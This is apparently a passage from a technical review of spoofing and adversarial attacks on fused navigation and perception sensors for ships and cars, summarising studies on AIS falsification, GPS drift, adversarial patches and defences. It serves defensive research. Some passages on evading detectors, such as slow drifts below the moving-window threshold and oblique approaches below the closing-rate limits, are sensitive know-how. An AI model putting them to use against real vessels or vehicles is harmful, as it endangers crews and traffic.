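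This assumes that each scan is an independent attempt, but a ship behind a larger ship or in the radar's blind sector may stay hidden for many scans. If 1% of real ships are hidden this way, the chance that the AIS contact is false never rises above about 9%, however many scans show no echo. The software would have to wait until one of the ships moved, or use the camera. DFCR subtracts a fixed amount for a missing counterpart, whereas a probabilistic test can vary the penalty with range, ship size and known blind sectors.

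### A false report or a change of route

A crew may falsify its own ship's AIS messages to hide where the ship is going. d'Afflisio (2022), in *Maritime anomaly detection based on statistical methodologies*, extended the comparison with radar to this case. The example is a ship that should sail around an area closed to fishing. Its actual track may or may not match the expected route, and its reported track may or may not match the actual one, which gives four hypotheses:

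| | AIS report matches actual track | AIS report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ship keeps to its expected route | Normal voyage | Hidden activity near the route, such as meeting another ship |
| Ship leaves its expected route | Open deviation | Concealed deviation |

d'Afflisio models a ship's velocity as fluctuating around a preferred value on each leg of the voyage. From the AIS and radar measurements, the software estimates φ, the difference between the reported and actual velocities, and computes

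L = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ,

where C describes the uncertainty of the estimate. This is the same kind of quantity as D² in the consistency check, but it covers a whole voyage instead of one pair of positions. It follows a chi-square distribution when the reports are true, so the designer can choose the false-alarm rate. A similar test compares the actual velocities with those of the expected route, and the two results together select one of the four hypotheses.

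The method needs at least one trusted source. Without radar or satellite imagery, the software can detect that the reported track differs from the expected route, but it cannot tell a false report from a real change of course. d'Afflisio assumes that the radar measurements are reliable and belong to the right ship.

In the main simulation, a ship sailed 15 legs in 12 hours and sent four AIS messages, while radar measured its position twice. The three false tracks were about 5 kilometres apart. The test detected false reports more easily when the false track was further from the expected one, when there were more measurements, and when the deception lasted longer. These distances and times suit a coastguard watching a closed fishing ground. An autonomous vessel avoiding a collision may have ten minutes, and it usually does not know the other ship's planned route, so it could compare AIS reports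 with radar but not with the route.

d'Afflisio also found, in simulations of ships that switch off AIS, that adding radar measurements sometimes made a deviation harder to detect. This happened with some timings of the measurements relative to the deviation. The consistency check shows how extra data can do harm. An offset of 96 metres has a 57% chance of detection in a single check. If the software adds a second pair of positions, taken where the false and true tracks coincide, it has more random error to allow for and no more evidence. The 99% threshold rises from 9.21 to 13.28, and the chance of detection falls to about 44%.

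D'Afflisio also applied the test for route deviations to AIS records of the *Ever Given*, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and it detected an abnormal speed 19 minutes before the ship ran aground. The analysis used AIS alone, so it would not have revealed a false report that matched the planned passage.

### Whether a vessel moves like its type

When a camera model mistakes a warship for a person, as in Tam's example, radar can reveal the error, because a person in the water cannot travel at 20 knots. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tests this kind of check on disguised uncrewed boats approaching a port. A camera ashore assigns each boat a class, and software checks whether the boat's motion, as measured by radar, is normal for that class. The attacker controls the boat's appearance and movement, but Reifschneider assumes the attacker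 cannot falsify the radar measurements.

Reifschneider first tried to deceive the camera models with digital patches on images of boats. The patches hid 5% to 29% of the boats that the models had previously detected, depending on the model and how much the attacker knew about it. In 420 attempts, no patch made a model label a hostile boat as a harmless type. A hidden boat still has a radar track, so a simple presence check can flag the missing camera detection. These tests used only 33 to 37 images per model and one method of making patches. In earlier research on cars, a similar method made a model classify a car as a bus in more than 90% of trials, so a stronger method might also change the label of a boat.

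Physical disguise is harder to counter because it does not attack the model. A boat built to look like a fishing boat may produce both a radar track and a camera detection, so it passes the presence check. Reifschneider therefore assumed for the rest of the study that the disguise had already worked against the camera.

Reifschneider took data on normal movement from one week of AIS records off the United States in June 2023, which held 95,849 tracks from 13,174 harmless vessels. The data were used to set limits on speed and closing rate for each vessel class, with each limit meant to flag 5% of harmless approaches. Closing rate is how quickly the distance to the protected site shrinks. For recreational craft, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. Normal closing rates are much lower than normal speeds because a boat passing the site can move fast while closing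 slowly.

No public recordings of real attacks exist, so Reifschneider combined recorded and simulated voyages. Each test began with a harmless vessel's recorded approach and switched, at a chosen distance, to a simulated run towards the site. The table covers simulated attacks by boats disguised as recreational craft that headed straight for the site from within 4 nautical miles. It gives the share of these attacks that each check flagged after the switch. The false-alarm rates cover harmless approaches by all classes.

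| Check | False alarms | 10 knots | 15 knots | 20 knots | 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.8% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 96% |
| Closing rate | 4.3% | 27% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Either | 4.9% | 27% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Closing rate, same limit for every class | 5.1% | 22% | 91% | 90% | 94% |

Even these low percentages overstate what the checks achieved, because most of the speed check's alarms at 10 to 20 knots, and the closing-rate check's alarms at 10 knots, also occurred when the software processed the original harmless recording.

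The last row shows that little of the success came from fusion and most came from radar measurements and the position of the site. When Reifschneider ignored the camera's class and applied one closing-rate limit to everything, detection fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The class mattered more for sailing boats, where a lower limit raised detection from none of nine simulated attacks to all nine, but those nine came from only five recorded trips. The class also helped with ferries, which normally approach ports fast. With one shared limit, the closing-rate check flagged 12 of 151 ferry approaches.

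Simple limits also outperformed three statistical models that combined many features of the movement. The best of those models detected about 80% of the direct attacks at 15 and 20 knots, and the other two detected 12% or less.

The checks failed against boats that stayed below both limits by approaching slowly or at an angle. In one set of 30 oblique approaches that began 12 nautical miles out, the two checks between them flagged only one. An approach of this kind took about 70 minutes, twice as long as a direct one at the same speed, so the defenders had longer to notice the boat by other means. If the boat turned towards the site near the end, the closing-rate check usually detected the turn, but gave half a minute of warning or less. In simulated direct attacks that began within 1 nautical mile at about 30 knots, the checks flagged all 24 boats, but the median warning time was zero.

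False alarms were most common among recreational craft, the class an attacker would most plausibly imitate. Of the harmless recreational craft, 12.3% failed at least one check, compared with 4.9% of all vessels. At that rate, a port approached by 100 such craft a day would get about 12 false alarms daily, and it might go years without an attack.

The limits would not transfer directly to an autonomous vessel under way. When two ships meet head-on, both travelling at 12 knots, they close at 24 knots, which is normal at sea but would trigger nearly all of Reifschneider's limits. A vessel would need limits based on ordinary encounters between moving ships. It could use the speed check unchanged to test the ship type given in an AIS message, since radar measures speed without relying on the other ship's transmitter.

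### Finding the vessel's own position from the coast

These checks require the vessel to know its own position, or at least to measure other vessels correctly relative to a known point. In *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022) developed a way to check a ship's satellite position against its radar and electronic chart. They tested it on recordings from sea trials in the South Funen Archipelago, a Danish area of islands and shallow water.

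The software first looks for the coast. In each direction around the ship, it takes the nearest radar echo as a possible point on the shoreline. It then tries out different positions and headings for the ship and calculates how well the echoes would fit the charted coast from each. For one echo, the fit is

p_hit × (bell curve of D) + p_random / r_max,

where D is the distance from the echo to the nearest charted shoreline, and r_max is the radar's maximum range. The weights p_hit and p_random reflect how often echoes come from the coast and how often from something else. The software multiplies the values for all the echoes and looks for the position and heading with the highest result.

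The second term, a small constant, keeps stray echoes from distorting the estimate. An echo from a ferry may be a kilometre from the nearest coast, where the bell curve is practically zero and only the constant remains, so moving the ferry another kilometre offshore would make no difference. The method also works without matching each echo to a headland, but it needs a coast with a distinctive shape. Along a straight beach, the radar can show how far offshore the ship is, but not how far along the beach.

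Buoys and beacons then provide a more accurate position. The software tracks objects on the radar over several scans and assumes that stationary ones are buoys. It pairs each with the nearest buoy on the chart, using the position from the coastline as a starting point. Without that starting point, an error in the satellite position could make the software match radar echoes to the wrong buoys. It can also mistake an anchored ship for a buoy, although Dagdilelis and colleagues say this was rare in their data.

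Two buoys are enough to work out the ship's position and heading, because their distances and bearings give four measurements for three unknowns. The result is less certain when the buoys are close together. Dagdilelis and colleagues treat the errors in the two measurements as independent to simplify the calculation, but acknowledge that they are partly correlated because the same radar measures both.

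The position estimated from the coastline differed from the satellite position with a standard deviation of 61 metres. For the position estimated from buoys, the standard deviation was 21 metres. Dagdilelis and colleagues treated the satellite position as the truth, so these figures include its errors but would not show a constant error. The buoy method works only where there are buoys with radar reflectors, so the researchers based the alarm on the coastline alone. This made the alarm available near any coast but less sensitive.

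### How long a false position goes unnoticed

The alarm depends on the distance between the satellite position and the coastline position. This distance varies even when both instruments work properly, because some coasts are easier to match and some charts are out of date. In the trial data, the spread of this distance fell during the first 20 minutes and rose suddenly after about 35. A fixed threshold would therefore have been too loose in some places and too strict in others.

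Dagdilelis and colleagues instead compare the distances in two moving time windows. In the published example, the windows were 9 and 18 minutes long, with the gap between them set to 10 minutes. One version of the test fits a bell curve to the values in each window. Another builds a smooth curve from the values themselves, so it can represent a distribution with several peaks. The combined system raises an alarm if either test finds a large enough change.

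To simulate spoofing, the researchers shifted the recorded satellite positions sideways by an error that grew by 20 metres a minute. In the case they describe in detail, the test with the flexible curve detected the drift after 5.8 minutes, when the satellite position was wrong by 116 metres. The test with the bell curve detected it after 9 minutes, when the error was 180 metres. In the earlier theoretical example, with a 30-metre radar error, a drift at this rate reached the threshold after just under five minutes. The archipelago result is fairly close to that, given its larger radar error and far stricter limit on false alarms.

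By the time of the alarm, an autopilot following the false position would have taken the ship about 116 metres off its track. This would hardly matter in open water, but many channels between islands have less room than that on either side of the intended track. After the alarm, the crew or the software could navigate by the radar positions, which had errors of about 61 metres using the coastline or 21 metres with buoys. The experiment ended at the alarm, so it did not test this.

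Jamming should be easier to detect if the receiver keeps reporting its last position. Dagdilelis and colleagues show that the error then grows at the ship's speed. At 10 knots, it grows by about 310 metres a minute, more than 15 times as fast as the simulated drift.

The researchers repeated the attack with 1,000 different starting times spread over the same voyage, which was useful because the coast makes some moments better for an attack than others. But they also used these 1,000 attacks to choose the window lengths and other settings, so the results may be better than they would be on a new coast. They report how much earlier the combined system raised the alarm than either test alone, but not its typical or longest time to raise the alarm.

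The false-alarm rate is even less certain. The researchers aimed for one false alarm a year, or about one in 6 million measurements taken every five seconds, and checking that rate directly would take years of sailing. They set the alarm threshold from values recorded under normal conditions. In a recording shorter than a year, even one value above the threshold would exceed the target rate, so the threshold had to be at least as high as the highest value recorded. A single unusual stretch of coast could therefore produce values above the threshold.

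The moving windows could also miss a slower attack. If the middles of the windows are 20 minutes apart and the false position drifts by 1 metre a minute, the average error in one window is only about 20 metres larger than in the other, however long the drift continues. That difference is small compared with the usual 61-metre error, but after five hours the ship would be 300 metres out of position. A second test with a fixed limit could catch the accumulated error, although the limit would have to be loose enough for the worst-charted coast on the route. All the published attacks drifted at 20 metres a minute, so they do not show how slow a drift must be to escape detection.

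In a later account, Dagdilelis describes the same aim as the paper's, an automatic second line of defence that looks for an attack's effects on several instruments rather than for the attack itself. The account gives no detection times or false-alarm rates from the project's ferry, the GreenHopper, so the evidence for the method still comes from the replayed voyage.

### A claim of 99% less error

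In *Cyber-attacks* (*Computers and Security*, 2026), Vasan, Hammoudeh and colleagues propose a layered defence that compares data from satellite positioning, inertial sensors, sonar and depth measurements, and also checks the control system's decisions. They report that in simulations it reduced error by more than 99% in most subsystems. The attacks included false GPS signals, corrupted inertial data, manipulated sonar, and interference with the autopilot and the collision-avoidance system.

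A percentage of this kind depends heavily on how large the undefended error is. In the Danish test, the alarm came after 5.8 minutes, when the satellite position was 116 metres out. Switching then to a radar position with a typical error of 61 metres would have reduced the error by 47%. If the simulation compared the two systems after an hour of the same drift, the undefended error would be 1,200 metres and the same defence would reduce it by 95%. After five hours the reduction would be 99%, although the defence would be working no better.

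The source that remains after an attack also limits how much a defence can reduce the position error. In the earlier example, an uncorrected accelerometer put the position out by 18 metres after one minute and by almost 1.8 kilometres after ten. If the vessel relied on that instrument alone, a 99% reduction would require an undefended error of at least 1.8 kilometres after one minute and almost 180 kilometres after ten. A defence can do much better if it has another way to fix the position, such as comparing the measured depth with the chart. But a depth comparison exposes a false position only if the charted depth at that position differs noticeably from the real depth under the ship.

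For a vessel near a hazard, the largest error before an alarm and the time until the alarm would be more informative. If a small offset never triggers a check, the error is not reduced, and averaging that result with those from several blatant attacks would hide it. In their summary of the study, Vasan and colleagues give neither figure. They describe a range of attack scenarios there but do not mention an attacker who knows the checks and tries to stay within their tolerance. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about adaptive attackers. Vasan and colleagues have published the dataset and code, so other researchers could add such an attacker and measure how much of the improvement remains.

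### Known truth and simulated opponents

Researchers can calculate detection and false-alarm rates from replays and simulations because they know which data are false. They can rarely do so with records of suspected attacks. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes a tool that searches AIS records for patterns typical of satellite spoofing. The tool found recurring patterns in areas such as the eastern Mediterranean and the Baltic off Kaliningrad, but it also flagged events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may have been ordinary data errors. Nobody can calculate the tool's error rate from those events without knowing what happened to the ships' receivers.

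Repeating a recorded voyage also allows fair comparisons. Reifschneider ran the same approaches at several speeds, and Dagdilelis and colleagues applied both of their tests to the same 1,000 attacks. At sea, the traffic and weather would have changed between runs.

The recorded Danish ship, however, could not react to the attack, and followed the same course regardless of the false satellite position. In a real attack, the autopilot would steer to correct the apparent error, and an attacker watching the ship could then adjust the false signal. Simulations can include an opponent who plans around the defence. In a later chapter, d'Afflisio used an algorithm that chooses the route on which a ship with its AIS switched off is least likely to be detected. Reifschneider's oblique approaches serve a similar purpose. Both simulated opponents are limited to the options that the researcher programmed.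 A real attacker might also send false AIS messages, interfere with the radar, or find a weakness in how the software matches contacts.

Faults that the researchers left out can matter just as much. Reifschneider used AIS positions, reduced to one a minute, in place of radar tracks. These positions lack radar's clutter and broken tracks, and the study assumes that every camera detection belongs to the right track. In the NavEYE tests, about one in six accepted matches between AIS and radar were wrong. If camera software made a similar mistake near a port and labelled the track of a ferry doing 25 knots "recreational", the ferry would exceed the speed limit for its supposed class and trigger an alarm. A disguised boat with the ferry's label could approach at more than 25 knots without triggering one.

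## Controlled attacks on fused perception in road vehicles

The attackers in the DFCR experiments did not know about the defence, and none tried to hide a real object. Researchers have tested attackers who know about the defence, and attacks that hide real objects, on cars. They have attacked fused perception far more systematically there than at sea, and can use large public recordings from synchronised sensors and two complete driving systems that anyone can download, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Whole reviews now cover road attacks, and one of them, *SoK* (2026), short for "systematisation of knowledge", treats attacks on multi-sensor fusion as an emerging threat.

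### Camera and radar under attack

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, the pair of sensors most relevant to a vessel. CRN and RADIANT detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the scene. The test data came from nuScenes, a public set of recordings from cars in ordinary traffic.

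The researchers altered the data from one sensor at a time, either the camera or the radar. They altered the camera images in eight ways: three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion caused by an extra lens. The motion blur imitates an earlier attack that used sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. For the radar, they falsified distances, added false points or removed real ones.

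The table gives some of the results. The detection score is a form of mean average precision, as in the Suzhou tests, but on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance errors are presumably in metres.

| Data given to the model | CRN, detection | RADIANT, detection | Cam&mmWave, distance error | DORN, distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera test**, unaltered | 0.473 | 0.363 | 2.04 | 2.38 |
| Vertical motion blur, weakest | 0.407 | 0.290 | 7.16 | 4.87 |
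| Vertical motion blur, strongest | 0.354 | 0.272 | 10.42 | 10.33 |
| Extra lens, strongest | 0.366 | 0.270 | 7.74 | 4.20 |
| **Radar test**, unaltered | 0.575 | 0.380 | 2.04 | 2.26 |
| 70% of points removed | 0.559 | 0.370 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| 50% false points added | 0.537 | 0.372 | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| Distances wrong by 200% | 0.530 | 0.365 | 2.31 | 2.64 |

Vertical motion blur cut CRN's detection score by 25%, from 0.473 to 0.354. Removing 70% of the radar points cut the score by only 3%, from 0.575 to 0.559. The paper does not explain why CRN's score on unaltered data differs between the two tests, so it is fairer to compare the changes within each test.

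Even the weakest vertical blur lowered the detection scores by 14% and 20%. Zhou and colleagues also report that it raised the error in estimated distance by 251% for Cam&mmWave, the worst affected of the three distance models. The error roughly doubled for DORN and rose by about half for RC-PDA.

The detection scores may understate the damage. Under most of the strongest camera attacks, both models levelled off at about 75% of their original score. The researchers altered only the front camera's images, and the cars in nuScenes have six cameras. The models may therefore have missed nearly everything ahead of the car while detecting objects in other directions as usual. If so, the radar did little to maintain detection in the blurred view. The paper does not give separate scores for the front view, which would show whether this happened.

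### Why corrupted radar made so little difference

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. The camera supplies a dense image, whereas the radar in nuScenes returns comparatively few points. The detection models commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that fit a proposal and use them mainly to refine the object's position.

The software discards a false radar echo on an empty stretch of road because the echo matches no object proposed from the camera image. For the same reason, it also discards a real echo from a car that the camera has missed. Such a model resists false echoes well, partly because it makes little use of radar, but it protects against hidden objects little better than a camera alone.

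The distance models use radar measurements more directly, so they are somewhat more sensitive to radar errors. Radar distances that were wrong by 200% raised RC-PDA's error by 21%, but the strongest vertical blur raised it by 175%.

However, the camera and radar attacks are not comparable in strength. The strongest vertical blur smears each point of the image across dozens of pixels, while removing 70% of the radar points leaves the other 30% intact. Cutting off each sensor completely would have given a common basis for comparison, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

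They also used general corruptions, which require no knowledge of the model, and did not search for the most damaging alteration. An attacker who knew how the software filters radar points could place false points where the camera had already proposed an object, and more of them would probably pass the filter. The small effects in the radar test therefore do not show that these models would withstand an adaptive attacker.

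### Misleading a fused detector through its weaker sensor

Three earlier studies used attacks designed for particular systems. The first, *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023), attacked six models that combine a camera with lidar. The camera is the less important sensor in these models, because lidar measures the shape and distance of objects directly. The researchers used adversarial patches to alter only the camera images. They assumed that the attacker knew the model completely and had recorded the scene or target beforehand.

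A patch on the back of a car cut the fused models' average confidence in that car by 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156. The models still detected other objects normally. A camera-only model's average confidence fell by 90%, from 0.955 to 0.095, so intact lidar data prevented only a small part of the loss. These averages don't show the share of images in which the models missed the car.

A patch on the road surface lowered the detection score for all objects from 0.824 to 0.353 in one fused model and from 0.886 to 0.553 in another, but hardly affected the other four. The two vulnerable models processed images with a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. Most of the others used an older type that concentrates on small areas. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one vulnerable model with the older type, the image areas it was sensitive to shrank towards the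 objects. Both types had detected objects about equally well without an attack, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the difference in vulnerability.

The researchers also printed the road patch and photographed it with three pedestrians standing nearby. They inserted these photographs into 30 recorded scenes and kept the original lidar data. The patch lowered the average detection confidence for the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the pattern still worked after being printed and photographed, but the test did not include a car driving towards it.

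All six models used early or intermediate fusion. Cheng and colleagues did not test late fusion, although they note that Apollo and Autoware both use it.

### One object that misleads two sensors

Late fusion does not help if the same object misleads every detector. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that neither sensor's model would detect them. Changing the shape alters both the camera image and the laser reflections, so the attacker does not need a separate method for each sensor. The attacker again had full knowledge of the models.

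Cao and colleagues tested four combinations of camera and lidar models from Apollo and Autoware, using 100 recorded driving scenes for each type of object. They counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, because no rule for combining their results could detect it in that case. The success rate was at least 91% for a toy car and 100% for the cone and a bench. Objects designed for one combination also worked against the others about 75% of the time, so an attacker might succeed without knowing exactly which models a car uses.

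Random dents of about the same size hid the cone from both sensors in only 8% of scenes. Ordinary damage would therefore rarely cause this failure, and a reliability test with random damage would have made the system look safe.

The physical evidence is more limited. In an early test with a lidar mounted on a real vehicle, the lidar model missed a specially shaped cube in 107 of 108 frames. Later, the researchers tested both sensors on a miniature road, where the two models missed a printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the cone in all 100 runs but stopped for a normal cone every time. Neither Cao's team nor Cheng's tested an attack on a complete autonomous car on a road.

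Smoothing the sensor data was the best of the simple defences that Cao and colleagues tried. It reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without affecting the detection of normal objects. Retraining one camera model on examples of the attack reduced the rate to 69%. They also suggested adding radar or sensors with a different viewpoint, but did not test either. Radar would not be a complete defence, because an object's shape also affects radar reflections.

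*SoK* (2026) cites later work on both attacks and defences, including a 2024 method for making such objects more effective against lidar in the physical world and a defence from the same year that looks for them while the car is driving.

### Drift that makes a filter reject an honest sensor

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on how Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, estimates a car's position. Apollo combines GPS, inertial sensors and lidar scans matched to a detailed map. The researchers assumed that the attacker could follow the car, track its position and control the position its GPS receiver reported. The attacker did not need the source code of the fusion software, which Baidu releases only in compiled form.

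Fusion usually limited the effect of false GPS readings. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false readings in a series of ten-second periods from a real drive. In 76% of the periods, even these could not push the estimated position 0.9 metres sideways, the minimum needed to take a car off a local road. Five lidar corrections arrived between consecutive GPS readings and removed most of the error. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the attack never moved the estimate by more than 8 centimetres.

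In 14% of the periods, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. These were mostly times when the filter was unsure of its own estimate or the lidar was unsure of its match to the map. A Kalman filter moves its estimate towards a new reading by a fraction

K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the estimate and R is that of the reading. It also rejects readings that lie too far from the estimate. The usual limit in one dimension is 1.96 × √(P + R).

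Suppose the reading has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and the estimate has one of 10 centimetres. The largest error that passes the test is then 62 centimetres, and the filter shifts its estimate by a tenth of that error, or about 6 centimetres. If the estimate's standard deviation doubles to 20 centimetres, a false reading can be wrong by 71 centimetres and still pass. The filter then shifts its estimate by almost a third of the error, or about 22 centimetres, so the attacker can move the estimate more than three times as far with each reading.

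Once the estimate has moved far enough, the correct lidar position lies outside the limit. The filter's consistency check, which is meant to exclude the corrupted source, then rejects the lidar position as an error, and nothing counteracts the false GPS signal. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

The researchers designed an attack that exploits these periods and tested it on six recorded drives. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, it took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and onto the wrong side in at least 91.3%. When the attacker had to choose the settings beforehand, after up to half a day of preparation, the average success rates were 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for crossing to the wrong side. Allowing for the car's steering response changed the results by less than 4%. Including that response fills a gap left by the Danish experiment,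 in which the recorded ship could not react to its false position.

The take-over effect is another reason to keep an independent position fix separate from the filter, as in the earlier drift example. *SoK* (2025), another review of attacks on vehicle sensors, cites a 2023 study that uses lane markings to detect sideways drift. The markings show a car's position within its lane without GPS, much as a radar image of the coast shows a ship's position.

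### Training a model to cope with one bad source

A learned model does not automatically make good use of redundant data. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explain this with a simple linear model. Its two sources share some information, and each also supplies some that the other lacks. Without noise, the model gives the right answer however it divides the weight for the shared information between the sources. Ordinary training therefore does not favour a safe division over a dangerous one.

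For example, suppose a model gives a weight of 1 to the information that only source A supplies, 3 to the information that only source B supplies, and 4 to the information that both supply. If the model takes the shared information entirely from B, noise in B produces a squared error of 3² + 4², or 25, times the variance of the noise. Splitting the shared weight evenly reduces the worst case to 3² + 2², or 13, times the variance. The best division takes 3 from A and 1 from B, which gives 10 times the variance whichever source is noisy. Adding noise to every source at once during training, a common method, leads to the even split instead.

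Kim and Ghosh therefore train the model against whichever single source would cause the largest error when corrupted, alternating between clean and corrupted data. They report that a camera-lidar detector trained this way coped better with noise in one source and performed as well as before on clean data. The main version processes corrupted examples once for each source, which adds computation to training. It is proven optimal for the linear model but has no guarantee for a deep network. The experiments used random noise, which is a much easier test than an attack, as Cao's dented cones show. The trained model also still uses the corrupted source, although it gives that source less weight.

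Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, went further by training a model to exclude the source that disagrees. They first found that an attack on one of three sources could override correct data from the other two, and that a three-source model under such an attack did not necessarily do better than a model using only the attacked source. The majority vote described earlier was more robust, because two uncompromised detectors could usually outvote a compromised one. A learned model combines its inputs without a vote, so a large enough change in one input can dominate the result.

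Their defence adds a small network that estimates which source, if any, is inconsistent with the others. Three sources can be combined in four ways: one uses every source, and the others each leave one out. The network's estimates set the weight of each combination. For instance, if the estimated probability that the camera is the inconsistent source is 1, only the combination without the camera receives any weight.

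Yang and colleagues' defence retrains only the part of the model that combines the sources, which takes less computation than retraining the whole model on attacked examples. In a driving test with a camera image, a lidar depth map and a depth map from stereo cameras, it improved object detection under attack by 19.7% to 48.2% compared with earlier methods. It also worked against attackers who knew the defence. Yang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on clean data.

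The defence assumes that only one source is corrupted. That fits the limit derived earlier, since correcting one false source requires at least three sources. However, the third must be independent, and the stereo depth map, like the image, comes from cameras. The researchers altered each input separately, but a pattern on a real object could corrupt the image and the stereo depth together. They also limited the attack to small changes in the input values, so their results do not cover a conspicuous patch.

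Training a fused model against attacks on one sensor can also make it more vulnerable through its other sensors, according to research described in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world. Training against attacks on all the sensors remedied this, but it requires more computing and a suitable model of attack for each sensor.

### Proven bounds and newer proposals

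A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. *MMCert* (2024) describes the first such defence for models with several kinds of input. The defence repeatedly picks a random sample of elements from each source, such as pixels from an image, makes a prediction from each set, and then combines the predictions. An attacker who alters only a few elements will miss most of the samples.

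A simplified calculation shows how this produces a guarantee. Suppose each of two sources has 1,000 elements, the software picks 20 from each, and the attacker alters 10 in each. The chance that a sample from one source contains no altered element is about 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The chance that neither source's sample contains one is 67%, so the attacker can affect no more than 33% of the predictions. If 95% are right without an attack, at least 62% are still right with one. The majority therefore stays correct whatever values the attacker chose.

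If the attacker alters 50 elements in each source, however, only about 13% of the sample pairs remain clean, and the proof no longer guarantees anything. A larger patch could exceed the limit, and blur of the kind Zhou and colleagues used does exceed it, because it changes almost every pixel. The method also makes many predictions for each scene, which takes time, and each prediction uses only a fraction of the data, so it may miss a small object. *MMCert* reports better results than an extended version of an earlier method for single inputs, but the tests were on identifying the road surface and recognising emotions, neither of which resembles finding a boat among waves.

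Work on camera and radar in particular is more recent. *SoK* (2025) cites RobuRCDet, a detector published in 2025 that aims to make the combination of the two more robust. Zhou and colleagues also outline a design but have not built or tested it. Their software would compare the distances from the two sensors using

e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar + ε),

where the σ terms are the uncertainties of the two distances and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When e is large, the software would reduce the weight of the less reliable sensor. In severe cases it would switch to a separate model that relies mainly on the other one.

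The researchers suggest working out which sensor is wrong by comparing each one with a prediction from earlier fused scenes. That could expose a sudden attack, but a slow drift like the one in Shen's study could corrupt the prediction as well. An attacker able to falsify radar data might also exploit the switch to a second model by first blurring the camera so that the software depends on the radar.

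### What carries over to the sea

Distance makes patches much harder to use at sea. Cheng and colleagues found that the road patch worked well up to about 9 metres from the car but had almost no effect at 10. The patch on a vehicle worked from further away. At 15 metres, a one-metre-wide patch still lowered the model's confidence by 78%, but a half-metre-wide patch lowered it by only 4%. They conclude that the number of altered pixels is decisive. A patch would have to be 33 metres wide to fill as much of the view at 500 metres as the one-metre patch does at 15.

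Such a pattern fits on a large hull but not on a small boat. Patches are therefore mainly a threat at short range, for example to a small harbour ferry approaching a quay. A zoom lens would reduce the patch size needed, because the target and patch would both cover more pixels. Blur is also a threat at long range. Salt, spray or a disturbed image stabiliser can affect the whole view, and distant ships disappear first because they cover the fewest pixels.

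A vessel moves more slowly than a car, so it has more chances to notice a hidden object. A car at 30 kilometres an hour covers the 7 metres used in most of Cao's tests in less than a second. A vessel at 10 knots takes about 97 seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for a marine radar to complete nearly 50 scans. The extra time helps only if the errors vary, and in Cao's simulation the models missed the cone in every frame as the car approached. A large ship needs much more distance than a car to stop or turn, which offsets part of the advantage.

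Marine radar is the main reason Zhou's results would differ at sea. If the fusion software lets a rotating marine radar report contacts independently of the camera, a blurred camera should not hide a large ship. But the radar would then have as much influence as the camera has in the road models, so false or missing echoes would probably do more harm at sea than in Zhou's tests. Small boats with car-type radar and learned fusion, like the one in Suzhou, are more like the road vehicles.

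Of the three attacks, the drift attack transfers best to ships, because ships also use Kalman filters that reject outlying readings. A ship normally has more room for error than a car in its lane, but its independent position is also less accurate. With the 61-metre error of the Danish coastline method and the usual rejection limit, a filter that assigned very little uncertainty to a false position would start to reject correct coastline positions once the false position was about 120 metres off. In the open sea there is no coastline to compare with, and an attacker may have hours instead of two minutes.

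These road experiments had no equivalent of AIS. AIS can help when an attack on the camera hides an ordinary merchant ship, because the ship still broadcasts its position. It helps little against a boat whose crew wants to stay hidden, and it gives an attacker another way to create ghost contacts, as in the DFCR tests.

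## What interference with ships at sea has shown

Since late February 2026, during Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel, interference in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz has affected hundreds of ships at once. Much of it is cruder than the drift attack on cars, which used carefully chosen false readings. The ships' experience shows what kinds of error real interference produces and which cross-checks have exposed them, but it does not test fusion software directly, because nearly all of the ships have crews.

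### The Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

On 10 March 2026 the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advisories to merchant ships, reported more than 600 GNSS disruptions in 24 hours in and around the strait. The effects included displaced positions, irregular AIS data and intermittent loss of signal quality (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*). Lee Willcox-Jones of the Satellite Applications Catapult, a British technology centre, told a UK parliamentary hearing that interference in the strait jammed 970 ships a day in June (*The National*).

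About 138 ships a day passed through the strait in 2025, according to JMIC (2026), and far fewer did so in the autumn of 2026. The June figure of 970 is seven times the 2025 number, so it probably includes ships at anchor or waiting across a much wider area. A jammed ship at anchor is unlikely to run aground, but its AIS messages may still mislead ships that are moving. In its update of 12 November, JMIC reported that the interference persisted in the strait and had increased in the Gulf.

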